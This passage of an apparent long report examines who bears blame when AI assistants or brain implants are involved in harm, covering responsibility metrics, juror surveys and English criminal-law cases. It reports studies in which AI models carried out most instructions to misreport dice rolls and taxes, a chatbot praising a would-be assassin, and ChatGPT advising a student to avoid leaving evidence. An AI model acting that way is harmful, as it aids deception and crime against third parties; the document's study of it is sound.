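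This works only if the company keeps the old model available for a while. Otherwise she must accept the update or leave, and she loses more by leaving as the assistant's memory of her grows. She would have more freedom if she could take her data with her, or switch off the memory and keep the rest, much as a patient might leave a study and keep the implant.

**Advance instructions.** A patient could state beforehand what doctors should do if the device changed her. Richter thinks this would help if she fell into an untreatable manic state and could no longer decide. He thinks removing the device would be too intrusive if the only change were to her personality, even if she had asked for removal in advance. Zhao and Lin also reject using Ulysses contracts, in which people bind their future selves, to override a competent patient who has changed her mind about removal.

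The Dutch patient's choice worked partly like such a contract, because he agreed to be committed to a hospital on behalf of a later self who might object. His case is easier to defend than most, because his doctors did not consider that later self competent.

Nora is competent even when she is angry. On a calm day, she could tell the assistant to hold any harsh message to her brother until the next morning. If she could cancel the instruction at any time, it would do her little harm, but she might well cancel it just when she needed it. If she could not cancel it, the assistant would enforce her earlier preferences against her present ones, a problem that Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. A fixed delay of one night is a reasonable compromise, because she would still decide in the morning whether to send the message.

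## Dividing responsibility between person and system

Consent covers what a person lets a system do, but not who is to blame when the system works as agreed and somebody else gets hurt. Suppose Nora works for a charity that gives emergency grants. She, her supervisor and an AI assistant each vote on every application, and two votes decide it. They turn down a family that qualified for help, and the family loses its flat.

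### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody may be to blame for some of the harm that learning machines do. He started from the traditional condition that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour well enough. A manufacturer that writes fixed rules into a machine meets this condition, and so does an operator who ignores the manual. But a learning machine changes its own rules during use. The programmer did not write the new rules and the operator cannot read them, so neither has the control that would make blame fair. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

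The argument fits patient X best, because her implant selected a pattern of stimulation that nobody had foreseen. It fits the charity less well, because although nobody could have predicted that the assistant would misjudge this particular family, anyone could have predicted that it would misjudge some. A person who knows that errors will occur and does nothing to catch them can be blamed even if each error is unexpected.

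Those who deny that there is a gap often hold whoever deploys the system responsible. The charity chose the assistant, benefits from its speed and can switch it off. People already hold parents and dog owners responsible for harm they did not intend and could not foresee in detail, and *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* cites ethicists who treat BCI users in the same way. The comparison is a stronger reason to make deployers pay for harm than to blame them for it. If a well-trained dog bites someone for the first time, its careful owner owes the victim an apology and the cost of the stitches, but hardly anyone would think worse of the owner.

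Another reply is to share the blame. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has argued that when many small, individually harmless contributions add up to a harm, society can hold everyone in the network responsible, whatever they intended, so that each has a reason to take more care. In Nora's case, that would include the developer, the charity and all three voters. The family could complain to any of them, but this approach does not establish how much each should have done differently.

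People could also take responsibility voluntarily. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that someone of sufficiently high rank accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. A victim's family would then have someone who must answer to them. But promising to accept blame does not give the person any more control over the machine, and an organisation may be tempted to get the promise from someone too junior to refuse.

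### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, although they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the human's expense.

One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the plane. The pilots made mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that height, and it returned control to them when the speed readings were unreliable. Blaming only "pilot error" leaves out the design decisions that made the error likely.

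Nora could end up in the same position if the assistant summarises each file, she has 90 seconds to vote, and the refusal letter carries her signature. The family would blame her, and the charity could truthfully say that a member of staff approved the decision.

Elish's term "crumple zone" fits only people who had little control, and the nearest human sometimes had a lot. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, had plenty of control and hardly used it. Using the term properly therefore requires some way to judge how much a person contributed.

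### How close each vote came to deciding

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to put a number on it. Their idea is to count how many other things would have had to be different before this person's action made the difference. If k is the smallest such number, then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Anyone who did not help cause the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have had to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, every vote for the winner was decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

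Suppose all three members of the charity's panel voted to refuse the grant. If Nora alone had voted to pay it, the family would still have lost by two votes to one. Her vote would have mattered only if one of the others had also switched, so k = 1 and her degree is 1/2. The same holds for the assistant and the supervisor. If the supervisor had voted to pay, the refusal would have passed by two votes to one, and either Nora or the assistant could have reversed it by switching, so k = 0 and each has a degree of 1.

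These numbers add up to 1.5 in the unanimous case and 2 in the other, so they are not shares of a total. They can also fall when more participants join. If Nora and her supervisor used to decide together, and a refusal needed both of them, each had a degree of 1. If the charity then adds an assistant that always agrees with them, and requires two votes out of three, each person's degree drops to 1/2, though neither has taken any more care. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Even so, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, a 2016 survey, reports that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

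The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a total among the parties who contributed to it. It considers every order in which the parties could join and averages how much each one adds to the probability of the harm. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, apply it to two driverless cars that approach a snowy junction and do not brake. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. The first car's share of the crash is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. The car with the better chance of stopping gets the larger share because its decision not to brake made more difference. The remaining 0.12 belongs to neither, since both cars would have skidded into the junction 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6) even if both had braked.

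The grant vote shows how the two methods differ:

| Who voted to refuse | Chockler and Halpern's degree | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| Nora and the assistant | 1 each, supervisor 0 | 1/2 each, supervisor 0 |

Neither method shows that the AI assistant deserves blame. A score of 1/2 means its vote played the same causal part as Nora's. Both methods also score only the parties included in the model. The developer and the charity's director have no vote here, so they get no score, although the director could have required someone to read the whole file.

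### What each person knew

Causing a harm is not enough for blame, because the person may have had no way of knowing they would cause it. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

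The degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the person thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. Suppose Nora votes first. From experience, she expects the assistant to vote for refusal 80% of the time and her supervisor 50% of the time, independently of each other.

| What the other two do | Probability | Nora's degree of responsibility | Product |
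|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 0.4 | 1/2 | 0.2 |
| One refuses | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither refuses | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.7, which is her degree of blame for the refusal. But refusing a grant is wrong only if the family qualifies. If the assistant's summary led her to think there was a 10% chance that it did, her degree of blame for turning away a qualifying family is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. If she had opened the file, she would have put the chance at 90%, and her degree of blame for voting to refuse would have been 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

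So Nora's blame depends mostly on whether we judge her by what she knew or by what she should have known. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same choice for a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effect. If the doctor had never heard of the side effect, the degree of blame is 0, but a lawyer would argue that it was well documented and that the doctor should have checked. The formula doesn't determine which standard to use. If the charity told Nora to rely on summaries and gave her 90 seconds a case, 0.07 is fairer, and most of the blame belongs to whoever set those rules. If she had an hour and the file was one click away, 0.63 is fairer.

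Chockler and Halpern leave out intentions and the alternatives a person could have chosen, although they consider both necessary for moral judgement. Their formula could also assign a degree of blame to an AI system that estimates probabilities, but this would not make the system a fitting target of blame.

### How much the human adds

The charity's director might want to know, before buying an assistant, whether the staff will still make any real difference to its decisions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, designed a measure for this purpose. It describes a person's average contribution over many decisions:

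human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final decision, and Y is everything the machine measured, concluded and recommended. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the decision, in bits, before Y is known. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If Y always predicts the decision, no uncertainty remains and the human share is 0. If Y doesn't help predict the decision, the share is 1.

Suppose Nora now decides alone, and the assistant recommends "pay" for half of the applications and "refuse" for the other half. She follows its advice 95% of the time and overrides "pay" as often as "refuse".

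1. She pays half of the grants, so H(Z) = 1 bit.
2. Once the advice is known, there is a 95% chance that she follows it and a 5% chance that she does not. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits.
3. Her share is 0.29 / 1, or about 29%.

| How often she follows the advice | Her share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
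| 50% | 1 |

A share of 29% may seem high for Nora, who overrides only one recommendation in 20. The measure depends on how unpredictable her decisions are, not on how many she changes, and rare exceptions add a lot of unpredictability. It therefore cannot distinguish good judgement from carelessness. Nora would get the same 29% if she read every file and caught the assistant's mistakes, or if she clicked the wrong button 5% of the time. If she checked each case thoroughly and found that the assistant was always right, she would get 0.

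Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simulated weapon that classifies objects as targets or harmless, and a human who always makes the final decision. They assumed that the human was perfectly rational and knew how reliable the machine was. The human's share of responsibility fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from harmless objects, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as good. In some simulations, the human and the machine also weighted mistakes differently. When the machine was three times as good, large differences in weighting raised the human's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%, because a rational person relies less on a machine that weights mistakes differently.

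These results support Elish's concern. An organisation can give a person the duty of deciding, which Douer and Meyer call role responsibility, while the person has almost no causal influence on what happens. They conclude that a rule requiring a "human in the loop" can be misleading, and can expose that human to unjustified liability and self-blame. The model also treated a human who must approve each attack the same as one who can only abort it, since both had the same information and power to decide. This equivalence depends on ignoring time, and in practice a person who has only seconds to intervene may well be too late.

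The measure is an average, so it cannot show how much Nora contributed to the refusal of one particular family. A later paper, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), proposes a version for single past events.

### Advice that shaped the vote

Both measures count Nora's vote as her own contribution, but the assistant may have influenced it long before the case arrived. Suppose two years of its recommendations have led her to regard a gap in rent payments as a sign of fraud. The family has such a gap, and she votes to refuse without looking at the assistant's advice. The assistant has changed her professional standard in the same way that flattering chatbots can change people's preferences.

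The effect on Chockler and Halpern's numbers can be large. In the unanimous vote, Nora, the assistant and the supervisor each had a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Now suppose Nora would have voted to pay if the assistant had not taught her that rule. Changing the assistant would then change two votes, its own and hers, and the family would get the grant. No other change is needed, so k = 0 for the assistant and its degree rises to 1. Nora and the supervisor stay at 1/2.

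Chockler and Halpern's method can account for this if the model includes the influence. In their example, one man drops a lighted cigarette near a forest and another pours oil on the dying flames. If the second man would not have started a fire without seeing the first one's, the first man is also a cause. But the person building the model has to know what the second man would otherwise have done. Neither Nora nor the charity knows how she would have voted after two years without the assistant.

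Douer and Meyer's measure can overstate or understate a person's responsibility. If the assistant breaks down for a month and Nora decides alone, there is no advice to predict her decisions, so her share of responsibility is 100%, although she is applying what the assistant taught her. When it is working again and she agrees with it almost every time, her share is close to zero, even for decisions she would have made the same way before she used it.

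They acknowledge that the measure assumes stable system behaviour and does not work while people are still learning. They suggest calculating it repeatedly until the result settles. This solves the statistical problem but not the problem of dividing responsibility, because the result may settle just when Nora has finished absorbing the assistant's standards.

Modelling a series of decisions would help in principle. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends Chockler and Halpern's approach to several parties who each act many times, and tests it on a card game. Correcting two flaws in one standard definition of "cause" changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on the method. If the numbers are that sensitive in a game with known rules, a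 precise figure for Nora deserves little trust.

The charity could still get some evidence by asking a new colleague who has never used the assistant to judge a sample of old applications, then comparing the results with Nora's. Differences might partly reflect Nora's experience, but differences that matched the assistant's tendencies would be reason to suspect its influence.

Personal assistants may make the problem worse. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) discuss a proposal that an assistant should act as its user expects. They point out that such an assistant also helps to form the user's habits. After a year, Nora might recognise everything it does as what she would have done herself, partly because it taught her what to expect.

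### Whom people blame

Most people probably assign blame without doing any calculations. For *Thoughts Unlocked by Technology*, Schmid, Friedrich and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,000 people in Germany in the summer of 2018. After a two-minute video about brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), 76.1% agreed that the user is responsible for actions carried out through a BCI, and 5.8% disagreed. A smaller majority, 69.1%, agreed that such an action is still a human action.

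The video showed a paralysed person successfully moving a robotic arm and a woman steering a drone. Nobody in it suffered harm from a decoding error, so the survey shows whom people hold responsible when the device does what the user wants. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had tried a BCI. Actual users are less consistent. Some blame themselves for errors that may have been the machine's, while Schmid and colleagues report from their own interviews that users tend to deny responsibility for failures.

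When the machine has some freedom, people shift blame towards whoever carries out the harmful act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which one party told another to make money, and the second independently decided to hack banks. Participants blamed the hacker more, whether that was the human or the AI, and judged the hacker better able to foresee the harm. By this standard, people would blame MJ Rathbun more than its operator.

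A court cannot make an AI system pay, so someone else must bear any blame that people place on it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a loss of data and a fake kidnapping that used a voice cloned from a woman's TikTok videos. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system, and 36% of them gave the system some of it.

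The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. Jurors often moved part of the system's share to the user or the victim instead of the company that deployed it. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and found it in 27% to 73% of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI. The range is wide because there are several reasonable ways to calculate the leak, but even the lower figure is enough to show a problem. Blame leakage extends Elish's crumple zone to people who never operated the system, such as the woman whose voice was cloned, who had only posted videos.

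These jurors were paid online participants who read short descriptions, and they did not argue with one another as real jurors do. They also had to assign every percentage point of fault to someone, whereas in ordinary life people can decide that something was an accident.

People may also take on more blame when they work with a machine than with a colleague. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes and tests this hypothesis. Participants imagined approving loans with either an AI system or a colleague, and rated their own responsibility for a bad outcome from 0 to 100. Such an effect could arise because people can share blame with a colleague but not with a machine.

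### Delegating a lie

People sometimes want to put some distance between themselves and an act. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on this, most of them with a simple game. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so lying paid. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a computer program report for them and chose how it should behave:

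| How the report was made | Participants who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

More people asked for a lie when they had to describe it less precisely. The results were almost the same when people could choose whether to delegate. In each version they had full control over the outcome, since they could have chosen honesty with a single click. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, a person who turned the dial to profit has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the false report.

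How much the participants are to blame depends on whether they knew what the dial would do. The interface let them say they had asked only for profit. But when the researchers showed the training data to a separate group and asked them to predict what a program trained on it would do, the most common predictions were correct. The dial's effect was not much harder to predict. If someone keeps an instruction vague to avoid knowing the details, it is fairer to judge them by what they should have known than by what they claim to have known.

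Köbis and colleagues also compared machines with human helpers. They asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both, and found no clear difference in how often people asked for cheating. In a second task, declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, people asked machines to declare slightly less of their income than they asked humans to (82.9% against 85.0%).

Human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95% of them in the dice game and 60% in the tax task. All the models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones. The results for the dial and the training data do not depend on these models, because the researchers used simple programs there.

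A warning added to the instructions made the models more honest, but general reminders about fairness did little for most of them. An explicit ban on misreporting the dice, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. A user who wants to cheat has no reason to add one, so the company that provides the model would have to write a separate ban for each kind of lie.

A human helper can prevent a lie by refusing to tell it, or take a share of the blame by agreeing. A model that obeys does neither, so more of the blame stays with the person who gave the instruction and the company that could have made the model refuse. Matthias's responsibility gap does not arise in these experiments, because the program did what its user could expect. Responsibility is harder to divide when someone gives a vague instruction in good faith and the agent tells a lie that the person neither wanted nor foresaw.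 This could happen if Nora asked an agent to patch things up with her brother.

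## When the law treats the act as the user's

If Nora's AI agent lies to the tax office, a court may have to decide who is to blame. Criminal courts do not divide responsibility into shares. For most crimes, the prosecution must prove that the defendant voluntarily did something the law prohibits (the actus reus) with a guilty state of mind (the mens rea), such as intending the harm or knowingly risking it. In civil courts, which decide who must pay for harm, carelessness is often enough for liability.

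### Is imagining a movement an act?

Lawyers have traditionally understood an act as a willed bodily movement. In the example from Rainey and colleagues, a man's robotic arm punches Alex during an argument while the man's own muscles stay still. Liv (2021), in *Neurolaw*, argues that on the traditional understanding the man has not acted, but she thinks it would be unfair to let him go free when someone who threw the same punch with an ordinary arm would be guilty.

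Liv's solution is to locate the act in the brain signals that command the movement. Instruments can measure these signals, so a court would still have a physical event to examine. She denies that this would make thoughts criminal, because the defendant must also have caused the result that the offence prohibits, and a thought alone cannot injure anyone.

Treating the brain signal as the act works for crimes defined by a result, but less well for attempts, where the harm never happens. On that view, someone who angrily pictures a punch while their brain-controlled arm is switched off comes uncomfortably close to attempting one. Rainey and colleagues would instead broaden the legal definition of action beyond bodily movement, so that a court could treat the swing of the arm, not the picturing, as the act.

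The act must also be voluntary, which means that the person could have refrained from it. Liv worries that BCIs give their users no veto, since the machine may carry out a command as soon as the user thinks it. This is less of a problem with a BCI that waits for a deliberate command, because the user can choose not to give one. A BCI that only monitors tiredness offers no such choice, and punishing someone for its output would be like punishing them for a sneeze.

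The man's state of mind depends on how the punch came about. If he decided to throw it, he is as guilty as anyone else who throws a punch. If the decoder mistook some other signal for a command, he is not guilty. If he pictured the punch without deciding on it, he did not intend to hit Alex, but he may have been reckless if he knew that the arm sometimes acted on vivid images and went into the argument with it switched on.

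Proving which of these happened may be the hardest part. In a 2018 paper, Bublitz, Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich describe an "epistemic gap" in which observers cannot tell whether the person or the device started the movement, according to a summary by INTERFACES, an international research project. In an English criminal trial, that uncertainty helps the user, because once there is proper evidence that the movement was involuntary, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was voluntary. The man's own feeling of control would be poor evidence, because a false display can change it. A log of the signals the decoder received would be better.

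Bublitz and colleagues conclude that existing principles settle most cases, usually by making the user responsible. They think this holds even if a computer controls the harmful movement and even if its software is self-learning. In their view, deploying a machine that could foreseeably act in unpredictable ways is enough for negligence or recklessness.

### Acting on an urge from an implant

A device that stimulates the brain may change what a person wants to do while leaving their movements under their control. *Emergent Neurotechnologies and Challenges to Responsibility Frameworks* (Cabrera and Carter-Johnson, 2021) discusses the possibility that defendants will routinely blame their implants. In an invented example from Scientific American's *It's Not My Fault, My Brain Implant Made Me Do It*, Ms Q, who has an implant for Parkinson's disease, is driving when she feels a sudden urge to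 swerve into a crowded bus stop, and she injures several people. The implant malfunctioned at that moment, and she says the bus stop was not there when she swerved.

In England, automatism, which means acting without conscious control of one's body, is a complete defence only if the loss of control is total. In 2013, the Court of Appeal considered the case of a man who had taken a sleeping drug with alcohol before a violent incident at an off-licence. A drug expert suggested that the mixture might have removed his inhibitions, and the court replied that "disinhibition is exactly not automatism". By that standard, patient X would also be guilty if she stole something while her implant was making her impulsive.

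Insanity is the other possible defence. The English test, which dates from 1843, excuses people if a "disease of the mind" prevented them from knowing what they were doing or that it was wrong. Ms Q could know both and still feel the urge. The Model Penal Code, which some US states follow, also excuses people who lack "substantial capacity" to keep to the law. Her case could therefore lead to different verdicts in different places.

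Her claim about the missing bus stop is stronger, if it is true, because she could not have intended to hit people she did not know were there. Such hallucinations are possible, as the *Scientific American* essay shows with a real epilepsy patient who saw his doctors turn into Italian chefs during stimulation. The essay suggests that Ms Q might remain responsible but receive a lighter punishment, and that she deserves less sympathy if she knew about the side effects. It also warns that strict rules could force patients to choose between risking prosecution and leaving a serious illness untreated.

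Ligthart, Kooijmans and colleagues, in *Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation*, consider a case in which a judge offers a convicted sex offender, P, a closed-loop implant that detects sexual arousal and suppresses it. After four years of good behaviour, the implant misses a signal and does not intervene, and P offends again. One view is that the fault only returned P to the self-control he had before the implant, so if he was accountable then, he is accountable now.

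The researchers also argue in P's favor that someone who has reasonably come to rely on an implant can no longer predict his own mind when it fails, so he may be worse off than if he had never had one. This explains why the urge surprised P, but it does not show that he was unable to resist it. Ligthart and colleagues find it easier to excuse someone whose device stimulates the brain erratically, a case they compare to the sudden onset of epilepsy.

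### Insulin and the ignored warning

The closest settled law concerns diabetes. Insulin, like a brain stimulator, keeps people well but can occasionally make them lose control. If they take it and do not eat, their blood sugar may fall so low that they become confused or aggressive.

In *Regina v Quick* (1973), the trial judge ruled that a diabetic nurse accused of assault could plead only insanity. The Court of Appeal held that the jury should have considered automatism, because any malfunction of his mind came from the insulin, an external factor, and not from the diabetes. Automatism leads to an acquittal, and the prosecution has to disprove it. A defendant who pleads insanity has to prove it, and the court may then order treatment or supervision.

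e-lawresources' *R v Hennessy* describes the opposite case. A diabetic man who had missed his insulin took a car and said he remembered nothing about it. The courts held that his high blood sugar came from the disease itself, so his only defence was insanity.

*R v Bailey* (1983) concerns people who cause their own loss of control. Bailey had taken insulin without eating and hit his former partner's new boyfriend on the head with an iron bar. The trial judge told the jury that self-induced automatism was no defence. The Court of Appeal called this a mistake but upheld the conviction because the evidence of automatism was weak. According to e-lawresources' *R v Bailey*, Lord Justice Griffiths said that a jury may find a defendant reckless if he knows he is likely to become aggressive or uncontrolled and "takes no remedial action when he knows it is required". Bailey might not have known, since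 the court thought the danger of skipping food after insulin was not common knowledge, even among diabetics.

Suppose a woman with an epilepsy implant strikes a colleague when her arm jerks. No implant case has settled the point, but the insulin cases suggest these results:

| What happened | Likely result on a charge of assault |
|---|---|
| A faulty pulse moved her arm without any warning | Acquittal |
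| She had ignored an alert that she knew meant her arm might jerk | Guilty, because she was reckless |
| She had ignored the alert because she thought it meant a low battery | Probably acquittal, since she did not know the risk |
| The implant stopped working and a seizure moved her arm | Insanity, because English courts treat epilepsy as an internal cause |

The first three results depend on treating a pulse from an implant as an external factor, like insulin. A court that accepted the one-agent view, on which the device is part of the person, might have to call the fault internal, in which case the woman would face an insanity verdict because of a manufacturing defect.

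Evidence of what she knew may be easier to find than it was in Bailey's case, because the device and the clinic keep records. But a record that an alert sounded does not show that she understood it. It would also be hard to call her reckless for ignoring another alert if her device, like Patient 3's seizure-warning unit, beeped almost constantly. A skipped recalibration also raises the question of what she understood. If the clinic had told her only that her seizures might become less well controlled, she had less reason to expect that she might suddenly hit a colleague than if it had warned her about jerking.

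A previous incident is stronger evidence. In 1997, the English courts rejected an automatism defence from a driver with low blood sugar because he had had an accident in that state three months before. They have not been consistent, though. In 2006, a judge directed the acquittal of a driver who had had three earlier episodes without warning and had not followed advice to check her blood sugar before driving.

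These cases make Bublitz and colleagues' formula look too broad for criminal recklessness. A user can know that her device learns, and might therefore surprise her, without knowing that she might hit someone. Ligthart and colleagues are also more cautious about self-learning devices and would not hold the user automatically accountable. They doubt that anyone can foresee and control such a device well enough for a court to attribute its behaviour to that person. They add that an offender may have accepted the implant because he was desperate to leave prison, which weakens the argument that he agreed to the risk.

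The distinction between internal and external causes has few defenders. *The defence of insanity*, by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, calls the case law incoherent and says the Commission will begin work on reform when resources allow.

### Paying for the damage

Civil liability for negligence doesn't depend on a guilty state of mind. Kiel-Chisholm (2024), in *Applying the Brain-Computer Interface Discourse to Negligence*, imagines an Australian driver with brain-controlled artificial legs who fails to give way at a junction and hits another car. The driver is negligent if the risk was foreseeable and not insignificant, and a reasonable person would have taken precautions against it. The court weighs the likelihood and seriousness of the harm, the burden of taking precautions, and the activity's usefulness to society.

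Kiel-Chisholm lists nine ways the braking could have gone wrong even though the driver tried to stop. For example, the decoder might miss her command or mistake it for a command to accelerate. He argues that a user should know about such limits, train with the device, allow extra time to brake, and use hand controls if the manufacturer provides them. He sets aside actual malfunctions, which raise claims against the manufacturer.

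Australian courts hold even learner drivers to the standard of a competent driver, and Kiel-Chisholm applies the same standard here. He also considers the standard of a reasonable driver with the same legs, since courts already make allowances for children and people with physical disabilities. The ordinary standard seems fairer to other road users, who cannot tell what kind of legs an approaching driver has, but it can be hard on a well-trained user whose device misreads one command in a thousand. In a civil case, English law excused a driver who was impaired by low blood sugar and did not know about his condition, but a trained user knows that her device makes mistakes.

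Bublitz and colleagues prefer strict liability, under which users pay for the harm even if they were careful. But they suggest reconsidering negligence liability when a brain-computer interface restores a lost ability, drawing on the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Someone who needs a robotic arm to eat cannot leave it at home as a gamer can leave a headset. Dasgupta and colleagues, whom Kiel-Chisholm quotes, would look at how much control the device gives, how well the user has trained and whether the user was careless.

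The two approaches can be combined, because the negligence test already takes account of the burden of precautions and the value of the activity. Not using his arm in a crowded room is a greater burden for a paralysed man than taking off a headset is for a gamer. But the same man might use the arm to play games, so a court should consider both why he has the device and what he was doing with it at the time. Anyone he knocks over suffers the same loss either way. Compulsory insurance would be one way to cover that loss without ruining the user financially.

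### Chatbots in the criminal courts

Someone who follows a chatbot's advice moves their own body, so there is rarely doubt that the act was voluntary. Defendants can use the conversation only to argue about their state of mind or punishment.

AI agents raise the question of the act again, since a user may do nothing beyond giving an instruction. An agent instructed to commit a crime resembles any other tool. When the instruction was innocent, the insulin cases offer a guide. A user who has seen the agent send threats and leaves it running, knowing it may do so again, is like the driver who had already crashed once. *Reimagining Criminal Liability*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, describes a project on whether the guilty act and the guilty mind are still adequate tests for AI and BCIs, with articles due in 2026 and 2027.

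The best-known case involving a chatbot's encouragement is *R v Chail*. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. BBC (2023) reported that he told the officer who found him, "I am here to kill the Queen." He had been exchanging messages with an AI "girlfriend" called Sarai. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed.

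Chail pleaded guilty, so no jury considered whether Sarai's encouragement could excuse him. At the sentencing hearing, according to the BBC, a prosecution psychiatrist said that Chail had planned carefully and had not fundamentally lost touch with reality. A psychiatrist who had treated him considered his relationship with Sarai "really pertinent" to a diagnosis of psychosis and recommended a hospital order. The chatbot was therefore relevant to the case mainly as evidence of illness.

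The judge accepted that Chail had become psychotic but found that his homicidal thoughts had come first. ObiterJ (2023), a legal blog, lists sentences of 44 months for the treason offence, 16 for having an offensive weapon and 48 for threats to kill. These add up to nine years in custody, followed by five on licence. The judge also gave directions under the Mental Health Act so that Chail could receive hospital treatment before moving to prison.

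Encouragement is less evident in an American case from 2026. In August, a Florida court sentenced a 25-year-old former financial analyst to eight years' probation. According to Lopez (2026), in *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT*, he had used ChatGPT to plan the kidnapping, sexual assault and murder of his former girlfriend, and his conversations with it led OpenAI to alert the FBI.

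A Missouri student consulted ChatGPT after damaging 17 vehicles, so its advice could not have caused the damage. Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) reports that ChatGPT advised him to stay quiet and avoid leaving evidence. The conversation ended up in the police records, and he pleaded guilty and received probation.

### Why persuasion rarely excuses

Criminal law generally treats a sane adult's decision as their own, whoever suggested it. Persuasion usually gives someone a reason to want to commit the crime, so it creates the guilty intention rather than removing it. The persuader may also be guilty, but that does not reduce the offender's guilt.

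English law excuses acts done under duress, but only when the threat is of death or serious injury, and never for murder. It also accepts that a person acting under hypnosis may be an automaton. Words can therefore excuse an act when they overpower or bypass a person's judgement, but ordinary persuasion does neither.

Even extreme persuasion has failed as a defence. An armed group kidnapped the American heiress Patricia Hearst in February 1974, and in April she helped them rob a bank. Her lawyers argued that her captors had brainwashed her, but a jury convicted her in 1976. A chatbot has far less power over its user than armed captors have over a prisoner.

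Courts sometimes give weight to pressure that builds up over time. In 2019, the Court of Appeal quashed Sally Challen's conviction for murdering her husband after hearing new psychiatric evidence and evidence of his controlling behaviour. The court said that coercive control was relevant because it might have affected her mind, but was not a defence in itself. The same approach would suit a chatbot user whose long conversations had worsened a mental illness, because a court could apply the insanity defence or reduce the sentence without creating a new defence.

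American entrapment law offers a better model for users who are not ill. Over 26 months, government agents posing as various organisations wrote to a Nebraska farmer, Keith Jacobson, until he ordered illegal pornography. In 1992, the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the prosecution had not shown that he was disposed to buy it before the government approached him. The defence exists to restrain officials, so it does not cover persuasion by a private company's software. But a court could still usefully ask whether a user had the idea before talking to the chatbot.

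The evidence on ordinary users gives little support for a general excuse. Eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot barely changed voters' opinions, and severe distortions of users' beliefs were rare in Anthropic's data. Those averages are weak evidence about someone as isolated as Chail, but they are a reason to look for vulnerability in the particular defendant. A general excuse would also be easy to fake, because many chatbots tend to agree with their users and someone planning a crime could collect encouragement to present in court.

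The transcript can help separate these cases, which is an advantage chatbots have over brain implants. It shows whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned the crime, whether the user kept rewording a request until the chatbot agreed, and whether the chatbot kept returning to the subject after the user dropped it. A user whom the chatbot drew in step by step would have a fair claim to a lighter sentence.

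## What makers, clinicians and operators answer for

A criminal verdict against a user does not compensate the people the user hurt. They can sue the user, but the user may have no money or may have done nothing wrong. The injured people may do better to sue the company that made the system, the clinician who programmed it, or the operator, meaning the person or organisation that put it to use.

### Products that learn after sale

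*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 directive on claims against makers of defective products. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not that the maker was careless.

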